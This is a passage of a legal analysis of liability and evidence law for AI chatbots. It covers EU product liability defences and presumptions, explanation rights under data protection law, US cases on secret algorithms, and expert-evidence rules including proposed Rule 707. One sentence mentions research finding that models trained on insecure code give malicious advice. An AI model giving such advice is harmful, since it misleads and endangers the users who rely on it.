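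The defence also depends on timing. Recital 52 refers to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The company that runs a chatbot can update it every day. If researchers publish a test in March that reveals a fault, the company will struggle to use the defence for a reply the chatbot gives in June, even if it released the chatbot the year before.

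Article 7 defines a defect as a lack of safety, and a few hundred test questions from kidney patients would almost certainly have revealed that the chatbot was unsafe for them. The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect because scientists cannot yet explain why the network ignores some descriptions of kidney disease, but that argument confuses the defect with its cause.

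In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a mineral water producer after one of its bottles exploded. Inspections could not find every hairline crack, but producers knew that reusable bottles could have them. A chatbot company is in much the same position if it knows that its model's replies sometimes contain dangerous doses, even if it cannot predict which ones will. Wagner writes that no German manufacturer is known to have used the defence successfully in 40 years.

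The defence might be stronger for faults that nobody had reason to look for. Until researchers reported it in 2025, one such fault was the malicious advice that models can give after training on insecure code. But unlike foreseeability in negligence, the defence depends on whether anyone *could* have discovered the defect. Asking the finished model a few dozen ordinary questions would have revealed this one, so the company would have to argue that knowledge includes knowing what to test. If a failure is extremely rare, the company could argue that no feasible number of tests would have found it, but a product that fails so rarely may not be defective.

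Article 18 lets member states keep an existing exclusion of the defence, or introduce one for specific kinds of product if it serves the public interest and is proportionate. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany keeps the defence except for genetically modified products. Wagner supports Germany's choice and thinks further exclusions for particular kinds of product would be hard to justify.

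### Do courts still need an explanation?

Rimkutė argues that EU product liability is now strict partly because of its presumptions, along with the absence of a fault requirement and the short list of defences. On this view, a claimant who can show that a chatbot is probably unsafe does not need to explain why, and the manufacturer bears the consequences if the mechanism remains unknown.

Grozdanovski, in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, considers this inadequate for a fair trial. He wrote when the new directive was still a draft, and argues that its rules on evidence mainly help courts check whether a company complied with technical standards. In his view, the people in court want to know how the system works and why they should trust its output, and they cannot properly challenge the evidence against them without that explanation. Defendants have the same problem,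 because they may be unable to rebut a presumption about a system that they do not understand either.

Grozdanovski is right that a presumption decides who loses when the facts remain unclear, without making them clearer. But Article 9 covers all relevant evidence, not only compliance records, so a court could read it as allowing supervised reruns of the model. A right to test the model would help the parties more than a general duty to provide after-the-fact explanations, because a company can choose explanations that suit its case.

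In *Black is the new orange* (2022), Padovan, Martins and Reed are more confident about explanation tools. They argue that these tools should let courts decide AI cases under existing liability rules until legislators adopt new ones. Reruns and retraining support their argument when one change makes a large difference, because an ordinary court can then decide what probably caused the reply. The tools help less in a case like the 40 percent example, where the best available experiment leaves the man unable to prove causation under ordinary rules and better software might only confirm the figure. An explanation of the network cannot then settle whether he should be paid, because that depends on who should bear the uncertainty.

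### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and late national laws

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims under national law. It would have given claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Wagner approves of the withdrawal, although he accepts that the product liability directive does not cover some harm that AI causes, such as damage to a person's reputation. If he is right that chatbot advice is not a product, the man in the dosing case would have to sue for negligence under national law, without the presumptions of either directive.

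Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal. Jahangir (2026) interviews one Socialist member, Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems but does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

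The product liability directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. The German parliament was due to vote on its law on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that month (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). By late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished their laws, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia, but in late November it still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished.

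National laws may also differ where the directive is unclear. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could let claimants use Article 10(4) even if their difficulties are less than "excessive", though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. Poland's draft specifies that a presumed defect is enough to trigger the presumption of causation.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. The national court must interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that is not enough, the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline.

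## What explanations and technical evidence do courts require and accept?

A presumption can spare an injured person from having to explain a neural network. Other people want an explanation, for instance of why a company turned them down. EU data protection law gives them a right to one. In a dispute over a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice spelled out what a company has to tell them.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

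A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

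According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though the company had given CK no new information.

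CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check all this.

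The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the assessment worked and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the score it sent her differed from the one behind the refusal, it must explain the difference.

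The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different.

A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The judgment also binds other national courts that face a similar question, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

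### Could a company with a neural network comply?

The Vienna expert's list suits a scorecard, which adds up points for each fact. A neural network has no fixed number of points for an address, because the effect of the address depends on the rest of the application. But the Court of Justice did not adopt the list, and a company with a neural network can follow the Court's suggestion by rerunning the network on altered data.

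Suppose an applicant scores 480 and needs 500. The company changes one fact at a time and finds that she would score 510 if she had lived at her address for five years instead of one, 505 if she were 45 instead of 25, and still 480 if she had a different job. She can understand these results without knowing anything about neural networks. She also learns that her age counted against her, which she may want to challenge.

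Changing one fact at a time can miss cases where the decision would change only if several facts changed together. If a bank refused anyone with a low income or a missed payment, an applicant with both problems would still be refused after fixing one, so the bank would have to tell her that she needed to fix both.

Shapley values would be a poor substitute. In the example of the two banks, they can be the same whether an applicant needs one change or two. A letter reporting those scores would resemble the "equal weighting" from which CK learned nothing. The scores also attribute the decision to the inputs in proportions that depend on the baseline, whereas the Court requires an explanation of the principles *actually* applied.

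Trust is the harder problem, because the company chooses which of many possible changes to report and the applicant cannot run the network to check them. A court could appoint an expert to check them in confidence, if the company has kept the version of the network that scored her.

The man in the dosing case probably cannot use this right. The chatbot answered his question but did not make the kind of decision about him that the law covers, such as refusing him credit.

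### When a person makes the final decision

The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA*, another credit case, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employer whose recruiters read the software's recommendations and then decide for themselves may still fall outside the rule.

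Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It applies when someone uses the output of a listed high-risk system, such as hiring or credit software, to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. A person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand that the employer or lender explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

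The EU postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so an employer could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before then.

An employer can explain part of its hiring software's role without examining the inside of the neural network. If its recruiters rejected 980 of the last 1,000 applicants whom the software ranked low, the software was in effect making most of those decisions. Explaining why it ranked a particular applicant low still requires rerunning the software, and an employer that bought it may need the developer's help.

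### American disputes over secret programs

US law has no general counterpart to these rights. People who wanted to examine a program have usually had to argue that a public body treated them unfairly by relying on it.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the developer kept secret how the program weighed its factors.

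The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without ordering disclosure, because Loomis could check the facts about himself entered into the program and the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. The court ordered that future reports with COMPAS scores include warnings about the program's limits, including its secrecy, its use of group data and studies suggesting bias against minority offenders. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but the judge cannot tell from them whether a particular score is wrong.

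In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), teachers challenged their school district's use of EVAAS, a program that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers over their scores. The software company SAS kept the program's equations and code secret, and the district acknowledged that it could not promptly correct a mistake because recalculating one teacher's score might change everyone else's. A federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that they had no fair chance to contest the scores. He did not order SAS to disclose the equations or code, and wrote that the proper remedy would be to overturn the district's policy. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not verify.

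In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide the source code and related documents for TrueAllele, a DNA program, under a protective order. Prosecutors wanted to use the program to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting, and the court wanted independent experts to test its reliability before the trial judge ruled on it. The developer had offered to let the defence read the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes and risking a $1 million penalty for a leak. It had also argued that reviewing the program's roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. Reviews of other DNA programs had uncovered faults, including the one in FST.

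None of these programs was a neural network like those that run chatbots. People had written the rules and equations, so reading them could reveal a mistake. The code that runs a neural network can be short and free of errors while the fault lies in billions of parameters that nobody can read. An order like the one in *Pickett* might therefore give the man in the dosing case error-free code that doesn't explain what went wrong. He needs permission to run the model, and perhaps access to its parameters and training records.

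He also has a different route to them, because the constitutional right to fair procedure, on which Loomis and the teachers relied, binds public bodies and not a private chatbot company. In a federal civil case, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that the other side holds. Testing suits a neural network better than inspection does. Judges can limit such requests if they cost too much, and can protect trade secrets.

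### What a judge asks about an expert's method

An expert who has tested the chatbot can present the results to a jury only if the testimony meets Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party that calls the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

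Federal courts judge whether an expert's method is reliable using factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). A judge can ask whether others can test the method, whether researchers have published and reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. A method can be admissible without satisfying every factor. Some states instead rely mainly on general acceptance, following *Frye v. United States* (1923).

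The table applies the *Daubert* factors to the main kinds of evidence an expert could offer about a neural network.

| Evidence | Can others test it? | Published and reviewed? | Known error rate? | Standards? | Generally accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores (LIME, SHAP) | Yes, by changing the input and rerunning the model | Yes, including studies of how they fail | Some methods did little better than guessing in tests | Few; the expert chooses the settings and the baseline | Widely used, but disputed as proof of a cause |
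| Features inside the network | Yes, by changing them while the original model runs | Partly; developers publish much of the work themselves | Not for the labels; reruns after a change have a margin of error | None agreed | Not yet as a full explanation of an output |
| Repeated sampling of one conversation | Yes, with the same model and settings | The statistics are in textbooks | Yes, a margin of error | Statistical ones; none for reconstructing a chatbot's conditions | Yes for the statistics |
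| Comparison of retrained versions | Yes, but it can be expensive | Yes, as a form of controlled experiment | Yes, if the expert trains enough versions | None for choosing the alternative version | Yes for the experiment; less so for what a careful company would have built |
| Failure rate over many questions | Yes, with new questions | The statistics are in textbooks | Yes, but forecasts of rare failures can be far off | Statistical ones for drawing the sample | Yes, if the questions resemble real use |

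Counting replies does well on most factors because it uses ordinary statistics and the other side can repeat it. Interpreting what happens inside the network does worse. But a judge can admit part of an expert's testimony and exclude the rest. The expert in the dosing case could tell the jury that activating certain features made the dangerous dose much rarer, even if the judge excluded the opinion that those features represent kidney disease.

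That opinion needs its own support. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court applied *Daubert* to engineers and other technical experts, and upheld the exclusion of a tyre expert who had inspected a burst tyre by a method that nobody else seemed to use. An expert who labels a feature after reading a few texts that activate it is open to the same objection. A good answer would be to test the label on hundreds of new texts, chosen before anyone sees the results.

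Even sound numbers may not support the conclusion an expert draws from them. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. The retraining example had such a gap, because the safer version helped kidney patients on average more than it helped those who wrote "weak kidneys". A judge should be reluctant to let an expert testify from the average alone that the design would probably have protected this man.

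The company's experts have to meet the same requirements. An engineer who blames the man's vague wording should have rerun the conversation with clearer wording and be able to say how often the answer changed, no matter how many years they have spent building chatbots.

Judges may worry more than they should about whether research has been published in a journal. AI researchers often post their results online long before a journal reviews them, and by the time it does, the model may be out of date. *Daubert* does not require publication for expert evidence to be admitted. If the other side can rerun an experiment on the model at issue, that is a better check than peer review of an experiment on a different model.

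### Experts who use AI themselves

An expert who tests a chatbot thousands of times may use a language model to grade the replies, because there are more than doctors can comfortably read. Rule 702 then applies to the grading too. Furman notes that the rule covers AI whenever a testifying expert uses it to reach a conclusion.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, a financial expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculation of the trust's losses. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it had reached its answer. The court asked Copilot a question about the investment on three of its own computers and got three slightly different sums, from $948,209.63 to a little over $951,000. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability.

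An expert can avoid this embarrassment by saving the marking model's version, instructions and answers, and by having doctors check a sample. Suppose the model marks 300 of 10,000 replies as dangerous, and doctors confirm them all. They also read 500 of the 9,700 replies marked safe, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. By the rule for clean tests, the share of dangerous replies among those marked safe is probably below

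3 / 500 = 0.6 percent,

or about 58 replies. The expert can then tell the jury that the chatbot gave at least 300 dangerous replies and probably no more than about 358. Nobody has to explain how the marking model works, because the doctors have measured how often it is wrong.

### AI output without an expert: proposed Rule 707

All the evidence in the table is about an AI system whose behaviour is in dispute, but AI output can also be evidence of something else. Proskauer, a law firm, cites an official example from a medical malpractice case, where an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on the report, but it is unclear whether any reliability test applies if a party offers it through a technician who only pressed a button.

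The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, reports that the proposal drew 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output in place of an expert whom the other side could cross-examine. *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that often sides with business,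 similarly argues that the rule would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases, and that it was time for a rule.

Another dispute was whether to apply the tests for human experts to AI output. Testimony published by US Courts (2026) calls for a rule "custom-made for its purpose", with standards written for models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, objected that the same AI output would then be subject to different tests depending on whether an expert presented it. His objection is persuasive, because a party could then decide whether to use an expert witness based on which test was easier.

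In May 2026 the committee produced a revised draft, limited to artificial intelligence. It sets out the four requirements in full:

- The evidence will help the judge or jury.
- It is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. It would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

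The note attached to the draft says that when nobody can explain a system, a judge should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the output to be reliable. The party can still show this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving, for example through validation studies, that the system rarely makes mistakes. The note also tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

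A training program that engineers wrote and ran sets a network's parameters, so the note is misleading when it attributes the difficulty to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself". Its practical advice is still sound. Under that advice, a company that argues in its defense that nobody can explain its model would struggle to use the model's output as evidence in another case, unless it had measured how often the model is wrong.

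The committee decided on 7 May not to send the revised draft out for comment because it first wanted to hear from technical experts and lawyers at a conference, which LexVisio (2026) dates to 15 October. It reported the decision to its parent committee for a meeting in June. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and their defence lawyers, proposed questions for the conference in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, starting with whether a rule is necessary.

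The project now seems to be fading. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Even before the conference, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule would not take effect for more than three years.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, which is to apply the hearsay rule when a witness repeats an AI system's output. That rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them in order to prove that it is true. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises his argument that no rule now squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor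 fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the hearsay rules already contain a developed system for deciding which out-of-court statements to admit.

### Is the man's screenshot AI evidence?

The screenshot in the dosing case contains AI output, but neither Rule 707 nor Bellin's proposal should keep it out. The man is offering the reply to prove that the chatbot gave him that dose, not that the dose was safe. A claimant might produce a misprinted label in the same way.

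The position changes if the patient later asked the chatbot why it had recommended the dose, and it replied that it had ignored his kidneys. If he offers this second reply to prove what happened inside the network, he is using AI output as an expert opinion about AI. It would be better evidence if an expert reran the original conversation and reported the results.

The company might claim that the screenshot is fake. For now, the person offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and his own testimony might be enough. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta about AI-generated fakes in court. Such disputes still seem rare in federal courts. Furman reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered one.

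The committee has also drafted a rule for these disputes, Rule 901(c), but has not proposed it. The company would first have to produce evidence that someone had used generative AI to fabricate the screenshot. The man would then have to convince the judge that the screenshot was more likely than not genuine. A general demonstration that chats are easy to fake would not be enough. The note to the draft cites a 2019 ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of such a demonstration with text messages, because the defence had not connected it to the case.

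A chatbot company is also better placed than most defendants to show whether a screenshot of a conversation is real, since its own logs should contain the conversation. If it has deleted them, a judge may doubt its claim that the screenshot is false.
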